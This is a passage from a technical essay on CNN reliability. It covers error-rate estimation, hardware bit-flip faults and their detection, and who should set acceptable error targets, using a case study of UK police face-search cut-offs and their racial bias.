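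Herd and colleagues also argue that a single pooled estimate is overconfident. Their weighted estimate for people matches the pooled one at 65.3%, but its uncertainty is 21 times as large, as if based on about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. This criticism is only partly right, because a random sample correctly estimates the average for the test set's mix of conditions however much the situations differ. The smaller uncertainty is therefore justified for that mix. If the mix changes, the pooled estimate becomes unreliable, and separate counts for each condition are much more useful because developers can reweight them.

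Those counts are accurate only if the information about each situation is accurate. If 1% of the clear daytime results were wrongly recorded as foggy dawns, the estimated sensitivity in fog would double from 25% to about 51%. Its uncertainty under the formula would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, making the less accurate estimate look more certain. Herd and colleagues tested this kind of mistake and also found that it made estimates for difficult situations too optimistic. They write that such mistakes increase the uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

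When the situation is unclear, CUBICS divides each result between the possible situations. If there is an 80% probability that it is day, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for day and 0.2 to the count for night. But the failure is also evidence about the situation. With error rates of 1% by day and 10% at night, the probability of night rises from 20% to 71% once the network has failed. Ignoring this brings the estimated error rates closer together than the true ones. If half of all images were taken at night and the system identified the situation with 80% certainty each time, the estimates would be 3.9% by day and 7.1% at night. Neither of the main experiments tested this part of the method, because the researchers treated the situation as known for every result.

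Defining situations in more detail would reduce the differences within each one, but the number of situations grows quickly. Ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 situations, many of which would have hardly any data. CUBICS also cannot estimate the risk from a situation that nobody has defined.

The current version never reduces the weight of old results, so they can hide a sudden change. Suppose a network has an error rate of 1% over 10,000 images, and then a scratched lens raises it to 5%. After another 1,000 images, the combined error rate is still only about 1.4%. Developers could reveal the change by using only the latest 1,000 images, but even if the network made no errors on them, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 0.3%. For stricter targets, they also need to monitor the camera and the conditions directly, because waiting for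 enough errors to reveal a change would take too long.

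## Faults in the hardware that runs the network

A fault in the computer that runs a network can change the network itself. Radiation, electrical leakage or a worn circuit can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. If the bit belongs to a stored weight, the network uses the wrong weight for every later image until the computer reloads the weights. If the bit belongs to an activation, a value that one layer passes to the next, the error usually affects only the current image.

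### One dangerous bit in 32

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and 23 hold its digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38. The filter that uses this weight then produces enormous values, which spread through the later layers.

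In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) measured how often flipping a single random bit changes a correct label. In ResNet-50, this happened in about 1.8% of cases for weights and about 1.3% for activations. Nearly all the harmful weight flips were in the highest exponent bit. Weights are usually close to zero, so this bit is 0, and flipping it makes the weight huge. Flips in the other exponent bits either shrink the weight or enlarge it too little to matter, and flips in the mantissa never changed a label.

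One bit in 32 is 3.1%, so more than half of the flips in the dangerous position changed the label. The others can be harmless, for example when the network replaces a huge negative value with zero at the next step.

Some faults crash the program, and error-correcting memory repairs others. The worst outcome is silent data corruption, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a processor producing incorrect results without any indication from the hardware. The experiments in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to disturb a small accelerator running ResNet-50. The host computer could detect when the device hung, but not when it returned a wrong numerical result. Pulses could also corrupt the stored model before the device began to process an image, so checking the weights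 only when loading them is not enough.

### Ten failures in a billion hours

Engineers measure hardware reliability in failures in time (FIT), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Hari, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques*, give these requirements for the upper three:

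| Level | Share of faults the system must withstand | Highest rate of remaining failures | Per hour | Per image, at 30 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 100 FIT | 10^-7 | 9 × 10^-13 |
| C | 97% | 100 FIT | 10^-7 | 9 × 10^-13 |
| D | 99% | 10 FIT | 10^-8 | 9 × 10^-14 |

Ten FIT is one failure in 100 million hours, so a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have about four failures a year in total.

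A network that misclassifies 3% of images makes 3,240 errors an hour at the same frame rate, more than 300 billion times the limit for level D. The two figures are compatible because they cover different causes of error. The hardware limit covers failures of the computer to carry out the network's calculation correctly. If a network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post on working hardware, the calculation was carried out correctly, and the error falls under ISO 21448 instead. Meeting one limit is therefore no evidence of meeting the other. For example, a chip that meets 10 FIT can run an untrained network.

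Strict hardware targets can be worthwhile even when the network often errs, because most wrong labels do not cause an accident. A system that needs six detections in 12 images, like Pai's, can tolerate isolated misses, but a corrupted weight can spoil the results for all 12. The hardware and the network should therefore be compared by how often each causes a dangerous failure of the whole system. If the network caused 10^-6 such failures per hour, or 1,000 FIT, improving the hardware from 10 FIT to 1 would reduce the total by less than 1%, and the money would be better spent on the network.

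Whether a chip meets its budget also depends on whether harmless flips count as failures. Suppose bits flip in an unprotected weight memory at a rate of 1,000 FIT. If every flip counts, the memory has 100 times the failure rate allowed at level D. If only changed labels count, Geissler's 1.8% gives 18 FIT. This is somewhat too low for a weight that stays corrupted, because the network will probably process an image whose label the flip changes sooner or later. The figure could then approach 3.1%, or 31 FIT.

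### Which corrupted results count as failures

Some changed labels are also more dangerous than others. Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 to sort traffic camera images into 11 classes. They called a change critical if it made an object seem less vulnerable than it was, such as a pedestrian labelled as a car or as background. Fewer than 41% of the changes from weight faults were critical, and fewer than 78% of those from activation faults. The definition excludes the reverse mistake, although unnecessary braking can also injure people, so the dangerous share is probably higher.

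The choice of measure can reverse the result of a test on an object detector. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into the weights of several detectors and, separately, into their activations, using 1,000 images from each of three collections. They measured average precision, which pools the detections from all images. They also counted the images that a flip had silently corrupted, meaning that the flip changed the number of misses or false alarms without producing an infinite or undefined value that would reveal the fault.

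Two of the results for street scenes from the Kitti collection were:

| Detector and location of the fault | Average precision | Images silently corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, weights | fell from 89.4% to 34.4% | about 3% |
| Faster R-CNN, activations | changed by less than 0.1% | 0.7% |

Average precision overstates the damage that single bit flips do to YOLOv3 and almost entirely misses the damage they do to Faster R-CNN. The corrupted YOLOv3 images contained an average of 59 additional false detections, with confidence scores close to 1. Because average precision ranks detections by confidence, false detections in a few images pushed down the correct ones from all the others. Faster R-CNN produced no additional false detections, but it lost a third of its correct detections in the corrupted images, which hardly shows in an average over 1,000 images.

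Counting affected images is more useful for a safety budget because it estimates the probability that a fault changes what the car detects at a given moment. But the count gives one missed car on the horizon the same weight as 59 phantom objects, and it includes bit flips that happen to correct an error. Qutub and colleagues therefore report severity separately.

They also simulated permanent faults, in which a bit is stuck at 1, on a video of 126 frames. A simple tracker ignored any false object that appeared in fewer than ten of 15 frames, or half a second. About 3% of the weight faults still produced a persistent false object, and nearly all of these objects covered more than 15% of the image. Combining successive frames offers little protection against permanent faults because they affect every frame.

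Injecting faults is slow, and a precise estimate of the failure rate requires many injections. *TreeFI* (2026) uses up to 72.1 times fewer injections than an earlier statistical method by concentrating on the ranges of values that most affect the failure rate. Like many such studies, it assumes that each fault flips a single bit.

Tung and colleagues found a different pattern when they simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor. They ran 63 small test programs and examined about 600 million corrupted values, about half of which had become zero. Among the ordinary bit flips, fewer than 40% involved a single bit, and the exponent bits were the least affected. Even a precise failure rate for single random flips may therefore be wrong for a worn processor, although it is more plausible for radiation that strikes memory.

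### Keeping activations in their normal range

The most harmful bit flips produce values far larger than any the network normally computes, so a program can check for them. Geissler and colleagues first ran the network without faults on about 143,000 training images and recorded the smallest and largest activation at each of many points in the network. In ResNet-50, the largest values were between 1 and 45, depending on the layer. They then inserted a check at each of these points. When the network is in use, the check replaces any activation outside the recorded limits before passing the result to the next layer.

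A value outside the limits can be replaced with the nearest limit or with zero. Zero worked better when weights were corrupted. One corrupted weight can make a filter's outputs enormous across the whole image, and reducing them all to the upper limit would leave a strong false signal. Setting them to zero has roughly the same effect as if the filter had detected nothing.

The tests flipped only sign and exponent bits, where flips do the most harm. With ten flipped weight bits, the unprotected networks lost at least half of their correct labels. Replacing out-of-range values with zero reduced this loss to about 1% or less. For activation faults, the remaining loss was below 0.5%. Overall, the reduction was more than 38-fold, which would bring the 18 FIT in the example above down to about 0.5.

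The method needs no retraining and no second run of the network. How much time it adds is less certain, because Geissler and colleagues did not publish a comparison of running times, and their software library handles some of the operations much more efficiently than others. They only rank the methods. Cutting values to the nearest limit needs the least computation, with one operation, while setting them to zero takes three.

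Developers can also build the limit into the network by choosing an activation function that keeps every result within fixed bounds. The usual function lets positive values grow without bound. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025), a flip in the highest exponent bit led to a mean error rate of 35.45% with the usual function and 15.02% with a bounded one. Most of the remaining errors came from weights between 1 and 2. The flip turns these weights into undefined values, so a program can detect the error and stop.

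Range checks are weak against other kinds of corruption. Half of Tung's corrupted values became zero, which is a normal activation, so a range check would not detect them. Only 1% became undefined or infinite. The effect of the zeros on labels is unknown because Tung and colleagues did not run complete CNNs, but it may well be milder than that of a value near 10^38. Range checks also add little to networks that compute with 8-bit integers, which already confine each layer's output to nearly the same range, according to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026).

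### Checking a convolution with one sum

Running the whole network twice and comparing the results detects nearly any passing fault, but it doubles the computation. Hari and colleagues use a cheaper check based on a property of convolution. Let w_k be the weights of filter k and x_j the values in patch j of the input. The dot means multiplying the numbers at matching positions and adding up the products. Then

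Σ_k Σ_j (w_k · x_j) = (Σ_k w_k) · (Σ_j x_j).

The left side is the sum of all the layer's results before it adds constants and applies its activation function. The right side gives the same number from a single multiplication of two sums. The check has five steps:

1. Before the network goes into use, the developers add up all the filters in a layer to get one checksum filter.
2. For each image, the program adds up all the input patches to get one checksum patch.
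3. It multiplies the checksum filter by the checksum patch, which gives one number.
4. It runs the normal convolution and adds up all the results.
5. It compares the two numbers. If they differ, it repeats the calculation or switches to a safe mode.

For example, a layer might apply two filters, (1, 2) and (3, −1), to two patches, (4, 1) and (2, 5). The four results are 6, 12, 11 and 1, which add up to 30. The filters add up to the checksum filter (4, 1) and the patches to the checksum patch (6, 6), so the check also gives 4 × 6 + 1 × 6 = 30. If a flipped bit turns the 11 into 75, the results add up to 94 and the program detects the fault. Because the checksum filter is computed before the network goes into use, the check also covers weights that change in memory later.

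Hari and colleagues estimate that the check adds 6% to 23% to the running time of three CNNs, compared with 100% for duplication. These figures are partly modelled because the researchers could not modify the manufacturer's closed software to combine the check with the convolution. A network that needs 25 milliseconds per image would take between 26.5 and about 31 milliseconds with the check. At 30 images a second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, which leaves enough time for the check but not for running the network twice.

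Researchers tested the check by exposing graphics processors to a particle beam. With the on-chip memory protection switched off, the check caught every wrong convolution result. With the protection on, it again caught every silent corruption, but too few occurred for a precise estimate. All the input values in these tests were 1, which is much simpler than a real image. The experiment is good evidence that the check works on physical faults, but it does not show that the rate of undetected errors is as low as 10 FIT.

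Two errors that cancel each other leave the sum unchanged, so the check can miss them. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so developers have to choose how large a difference to tolerate. The check covers only convolutions. Hari and colleagues suggest a similar check for layers that connect every input to every output, and duplication for the rest, which makes up less than 1.4% of the computation in the two ResNet networks they studied. If the fault is permanent, repeating the calculation on the same circuit may give the same wrong result, so the system needs a spare circuit.

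Another way to save time is to duplicate only the calculations that matter most. *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee* (Doran and Veljanovska, 2024) proposes this for a network that reads traffic signs. The network may report a stop sign only if a separate, redundantly executed calculation confirms that the shape is an octagon, while a no-parking sign needs no confirmation. This protects against false stop signs, but not against faults that make the network overlook a real one, because there is then no report to confirm.

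### Images that are still usable

A checksum raises an alarm for any numerical change, including the great majority that would not alter a label. This hardly matters in a car, because at 1,000 FIT the computer would repeat a calculation only about once in a million hours. Faults are more frequent in space, and a satellite has little power to spare. In *A Neural Network Based Fault Management Scheme for Reliable Image Processing*, Biasielli, Bolchini and colleagues therefore check whether a damaged image is still usable instead of whether it is exact.

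One system runs each processing step twice and compares the two resulting images. If the share of pixels that differ is below a threshold, it accepts the image. Otherwise, a small CNN examines the original image and the pattern of differences, and predicts whether the final result will still be usable. For a program that marks buildings in aerial photographs, a result is usable if the marked areas overlap with the fault-free ones by at least 85%. The system repeats the step only if the CNN rejects the image.

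This saved 14.89% of the time for the building program and 34.72% for the land-classification program, compared with repeating the work after any difference. The system wrongly accepted unusable images in 0.3% and 1.6% of cases, respectively. All these percentages refer only to images that a fault had corrupted. Images without faults take as long as before, so if faults affected one image in 1,000, the building program would save only about 0.015% of its total time.

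Biasielli and colleagues restrict the method to tasks that are not safety-critical. In a car, it would save almost nothing because faults are so rare. It would also add another network whose errors the developers would have to limit.

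## Who should set the target

Biasielli and colleagues count a processed image as usable if it overlaps with the correct result by at least 85%. Pai classes a lost warning as a minor failure. The developers of IDx-DR worked to a minimum sensitivity of 85%. Testing whether a system meets such a level can't show that the level is right, because that depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.

### Evidence and the cost of a mistake

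Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of choice since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner points out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

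Whoever sets the confidence level for a test of a CNN has to decide how much harm would result if the network passed but was less reliable than required. The example in ISO 21448 uses 67% for unnecessary braking, while Kläs and colleagues require 99.99% for missed stop signs. A statistician can explain what each figure means, but can't choose between them on statistical grounds alone.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others, without accepting or rejecting it themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The same batch might go to children or to animals, so how serious a mistake would be depends on how the batch is used, which the scientist can't know.

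Jeffrey's division of labour works when a network gives a calibrated probability to somebody who has time to use it. A doctor who learns that a patient has a 10% chance of retinopathy can decide whether a referral is worthwhile. But a driverless train has to brake or keep going, and whoever programmed its cut-off has already decided how many false alarms are worth one missed obstacle. A programmer who left the cut-off at 50% without thinking about it has still treated the two errors as equally harmful.

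Developers can still follow Jeffrey some of the way by publishing the error rates at several cut-offs and letting someone else choose. This separates most, but not all, of the value judgement from the measurement. Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face the same problem earlier, when they decide what to record as evidence. In her main example, pathologists examined one dioxin study's rat liver slides on three occasions and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Labelling doubtful retinal photographs as healthy rather than diseased makes a network look better at detecting disease. Developers also decide which rare cases to collect and whether training should penalize a miss more than a false alarm.

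Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is correct. This objection is weaker than Douglas's, because a scientist can also report how uncertain the probability is. People with very different values can use a miss rate of 4% to 6% if they know how the testers labelled the images. Expertise in networks is therefore a good reason to let someone measure the error rate, but not enough reason to let them decide how high it may be.

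### Six possible decision-makers

| Who decides | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the network and its tests best | Pays for more testing and profits from sales | To customers, and to courts after harm | Days or weeks |
| Standards committee | Pools experience from many companies | Many members work for those companies | Weak | Years |
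| Regulator | Can demand data on many products | May fear blame for accidents more than for delays | To ministers and courts | Months or years |
| Professional user | Knows the local conditions | Often gains from detections while others bear the errors | To employers and courts | Immediate |
| Elected legislature | Mostly indirect | May neglect groups with few votes | To voters | Years |
| People exposed to the errors | Know what an error would do to them | May ignore costs that fall on others | None to other groups | Slow to consult |

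A developer can see from the test results how many more false alarms another percentage point of sensitivity would bring, and can change a cut-off in an afternoon. But the developer has a conflict of interest, because it pays for improvements while patients or pedestrians are harmed by the errors that remain. Liability reduces this conflict only where the victim can find out that the network was at fault. A patient whose retinopathy progresses for a year after a false all-clear may never realize that the network missed it.

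Standards committees include people who have seen many systems fail, and a common standard stops companies from competing by lowering their targets. But companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, and patient groups usually can't. Public access to the finished standards has also been a problem. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety standards, that the public interest required that they be disclosed.

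A regulator can require a company to disclose its failures as well as its successes. But the regulator is blamed more for approving a dangerous detector than for holding back a useful one for three years, because journalists can name the people who died but nobody can say which deaths the delayed detector would have prevented.

Professional users know things that a distant authority doesn't, such as how many specialists a clinic has to examine the patients it refers. But their incentives can conflict with patients' interests. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. More of them sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had used no AI. A hospital that fears such verdicts may refer every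 flagged patient, regardless of the effect on those who don't need a referral.

Elected legislatures have the best claim to decide whose losses count, because they can weigh a cheaper railway against safer level crossings and voters can remove them. But legislatures are badly placed to choose between 10^-7 and 10^-8 failures per hour, and a number written into a statute is hard to update when the technology changes.

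The people exposed to the errors have a different kind of claim to set the target, since they will live with the result. But different errors usually harm different people. A missed face match may leave a burglary unsolved, while a false match may send the police to an innocent person's home. Giving everyone a veto would prevent any use of the network, and consulting only one group would favour that group.

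No candidate does well on every count, so it makes sense to divide the decision. A legislature can decide whose harm counts and who may set the reliability level. A regulator can then set that level in public, after hearing from the people each kind of error would harm, using error rates that developers and users must supply. Users could adjust a cut-off for local conditions, but only within published limits.

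### Who decides under current law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets no maximum error rate. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and providers, the companies that put them on the market, to declare that level in the instructions. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after all precautions must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgement. Providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. For many kinds of system they also assess their own compliance, so in practice the provider makes the first judgement and an authority may challenge it later.

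Harmonised standards could narrow this freedom. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. If a standard gave a maximum miss rate, the committee that wrote it would in effect set the target, but if it specified only how to measure and document errors, the provider would still choose. A general standard is more likely to specify only measurement and documentation, because the Act covers systems as different as exam marking and face recognition. Dong and colleagues also argue against a generic or fixed answer while the technology is changing so quickly.

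Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For cars, trains and aircraft, the Act as adopted in 2024 instead obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing the rules for each sector.

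In the United States, the FDA decides on medical devices case by case. A developer proposes a use and submits evidence of performance, and the agency judges whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. When it authorized IDx-DR, it accepted one system with measured error rates for a particular group of patients. It also created a category for similar devices, whose makers must report sensitivity and specificity but don't have to reach a fixed minimum. This approach gives a definite answer about one product, and an official body is responsible for that answer. It is less useful to a developer who needs to know at the start of a project how reliable the system must be.

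The UK Parliament set the required safety level for self-driving vehicles in law, but in words rather than numbers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The principles must also aim to make roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The "careful and competent" standard resembles the test for dangerous driving in British criminal law, which courts use to judge what one driver did on one occasion. It doesn't specify how many pedestrians per million a camera may miss, so ministers and engineers still have to convert it into a rate. Its advantage over the EU's "appropriate" is that anyone who thinks the rate is too lenient can compare it with the safety of a careful and competent driver.

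### The cut-off for police face searches

A dispute over a police cut-off became public in Britain in December 2025, and none of these laws settled it. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown person, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The search program scores each photograph for similarity and returns those above the cut-off as possible matches. Police forces and other agencies make around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check every match, and the results count as intelligence, not evidence.

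The program is version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. Neither the Home Office's summary nor the full test report identifies the matcher's architecture, so it may not be a CNN, but choosing a cut-off works the same way for any program that produces a score.

The test is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office commissioned. Testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the person's own photograph was in the collection, and in 3,914 it was not. The table shows how often the program found the right person in the first case, and how often it returned somebody else in the second:

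| Cut-off | Right person found | False match, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% |

This is close to what Jeffrey wanted from experts, and it shows a decision-maker the trade-off between missed and false matches. Suppose the person sought is in the collection in 500 of 1,000 searches. Lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.80 would find eight more of the right people and add false matches in about 12 searches. Lowering it again to 0.75 would find two or three more and add false matches in 52. Whoever chooses 0.75 over 0.80 accepts about 21 extra false matches for each extra correct one.

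At 0.80, false matches were also more common for Asian people (4.0%) than for white people (0.04%), and for people under 42 than for those over 42. The rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women at this setting, but that ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women probably represents a single false match. At 0.70 the ratio was only about five, but the gap grew from ten percentage points to 57. A rule that limited the ratio between groups would therefore favour the lower cut-off here, although that cut-off is worse for everyone.

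A strict cut-off doesn't treat all groups alike either. At 0.90 the program made no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. Being overlooked is an advantage for a suspect but a disadvantage for a missing person whom the police are trying to identify.

The false matches affect people in the collection, not the person in the searched picture. Their number also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated the results at 0.70 as if police had searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women made up 9% of the false top matches but only about 1% of those arrests, while white men made up 29% of the false top matches and 69% of the arrests.

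Police leaders knew about the problem more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents the heads of the forces, ordered a higher cut-off. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which describes a later official inspection, dates both the announcement of the increase and its reversal to November 2024.

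The higher cut-off had reduced the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer would return a possible match. The documents describe a significant loss of operational effectiveness, but the fall alone doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. If the pictures had been as good as the laboratory's and the new cut-off was no higher than 0.90, lost correct matches would account for only about one of the 42 percentage points. Pictures from security cameras are usually much worse, so the search probably lost more correct matches than that. Checking a sample of the lost matches against the outcome of each investigation would have given far better evidence than the complaints.

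The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off the police now use. The Home Office states that, at the operational setting, the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches for someone in the collection. In the laboratory's table, that rate fits a cut-off of about 0.80 or lower.

The chiefs had a serious argument for the lower setting, since a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified, while a false one should do little harm if two people check it. But the checks are not dependable enough to support this argument. In a survey that Biometric Update describes, nearly two thirds of database users recalled no facial recognition training in the past year, and about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial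 recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces had audited the required number of searches, and that 22 had submitted incomplete figures or none.

A visual check can also repeat the program's mistake, because the program selects people who look alike. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after a retrospective face search wrongly linked him to a burglary. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that officers made their own visual assessment before the arrest, and that Thames Valley Police acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed to it. The inspectors could not establish whether bias in the national program had led to any wrongful arrests.

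Outside authorities learned of the matter late. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier despite regular contact. Responsibility was also divided. In *Police*, an answer to Parliament, the minister Jones (2025) describes the Home Office as the provider of the system and the forces as its users, who had to assure themselves that they were meeting their duty to consider equality. That duty requires public bodies to take account of discrimination but sets no limit on false matches.

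Since then the Home Office and the police have reissued guidance, updated their equality assessments and asked for the inspection. In August 2026 the ICO noted these steps in *Facial recognition in policing* and reserved the right to take further action. The inspectorate, HMICFRS, lists 16 recommendations in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* and notes that no comprehensive statute governs the technology. The Home Office has chosen a replacement matcher from Idemia, which it says showed no significant bias in independent tests. In December 2025 it expected the replacement to be in use in 2026, but by November 2026 the plan had moved to 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

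That plan also includes a new law, compulsory evidence from independent bias tests and an oversight body that can pause deployments. The chiefs had raised and lowered the cut-off within weeks, but 16 months after ministers first announced a legal framework in July 2025, the government was still describing what the law would contain. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that William Webster, the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, wants to know who will decide whether each application is acceptable. Sampson, who used to hold the post, points out in *Why the latest consultation on UK police biometrics watchdog leaves too many questions* that the police already follow a statutory code for forensic science and use type approval, which means testing a kind of device against a standard before anyone may use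 it, and he asks why face recognition should be different.

Type approval would be an improvement if it covered the cut-off as well as the software. A lower cut-off might be defensible for murders and missing people but not for shoplifting. The process in 2024 was wrong because those who wanted the leads chose the cut-off in private, and the people in the photographs had no say. Civil liberties groups have since asked for published figures on matches, arrests and wrongful identifications, which any authority would need to choose better.

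### How much error people say they accept

One way to give the people exposed to errors a say is to ask them what error rate they would accept. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), after a program that grades arthritis in knee X-rays misclassified its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital. Employees of the radiology department accepted an average error rate of 11.3% for humans but 6.8% for AI. The survey covered one department and a low-risk task, and the staff may have been thinking of their own jobs. Patients might answer differently, especially if the question separated a slightly wrong grade from a missed disease.

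Liu, Yang and Xu used a less direct question in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They presented 499 people with different levels of traffic risk, either for self-driving or for human-driven vehicles, and recorded how many accepted each level. They then fitted a curve of the form

share who accept = a − b × log(risk)

for each kind of vehicle, and compared the risks at which the two curves gave the same share. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe for equally many people to tolerate them. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it had to be about 100 times lower than the current risk on the roads. Because each person judged only one kind of vehicle, nobody could simply apply a rule that machines should do better. But the difference between a factor of five and a factor of 100 comes from the meaning of "accept", so the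 study can't give a regulator a single number.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan studied why people make such demands in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. They found that people trust algorithms less than humans, and that many consider themselves better drivers than average, so a car that drives as well as the average person would seem like a step backwards to them. They conclude that consumers may demand unrealistically high safety before they adopt self-driving cars, and that these attitudes are hard to change.

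People do not always hold machines to a stricter standard than human experts. For *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction but accept even fewer errors* (2021), Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about predictions of credit default, reoffending, job suitability and health behaviour. They reported no consistent difference between the errors that people accepted from algorithms and from human experts. Most respondents thought the algorithms made fewer errors than they do, and were willing to accept fewer still. In some of these areas, respondents' circumstances, such as unemployment or income, affected which errors they would accept, as one would expect if people consider which mistake might happen to them.

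Research for the ICO found that people support police use of face recognition if it is accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy. The UK government's consultation received 13,845 responses, many of them arguing for use only where there is a clear need, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. Because respondents chose to take part, their answers can show what objections people have but not how common those objections are among the public. Testing whether a system is accurate enough also requires a numerical target.

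All these answers are stated preferences, so someone can demand a car 100 times as safe as a human driver without having to pay for it or wait 20 years. Few people have a feel for the difference between one death in 100 million miles and one in a billion, so the wording of a question can have a large effect on the answers. A better survey would present the choice that the decision-maker faces. For a retinal system, it might ask whether people prefer screening this year that misses 13 in 100 cases, or screening in three years that misses five. Surveys can show which errors people mind most and whether groups disagree, but they are a poor source for the target itself.

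### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

There are good reasons to hold a network to a higher standard of reliability than a person in some cases. A network often costs little to run, so people may use it more, and a lower error rate can then still produce more errors. If a program makes half as many mistakes per search as an officer comparing photographs, but the police search ten times as often, the number of mistakes rises fivefold. The mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Cars that run copies of one network will all miss the same kind of pedestrian, whereas human drivers have different weaknesses.

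Consent also matters in setting the target. A passenger who chooses a self-driving taxi gets something in return for the risk, unlike a pedestrian on its route or a person whose custody photograph stays in a database. It is reasonable to protect such people more strictly than the average error rate would require, and to limit errors for each group as well as in total.

Uncertainty about a new network's error rate is a weaker reason for setting a stricter target than it seems. The error rate of human drivers is better known because there is a century of accident statistics. But an upper confidence bound on the network's error rate already allows for the uncertainty from a limited number of tests. Requiring a lower true error rate as well would count that uncertainty twice, unless the extra margin covers something the test could not, such as new conditions.

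Delaying release to meet a higher target can also cause harm. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the research organization RAND compared policies for releasing self-driving cars under 500 sets of assumptions. One policy allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In their model, early release saved more lives in nearly all cases, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives in the United States. These results depend on how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve.

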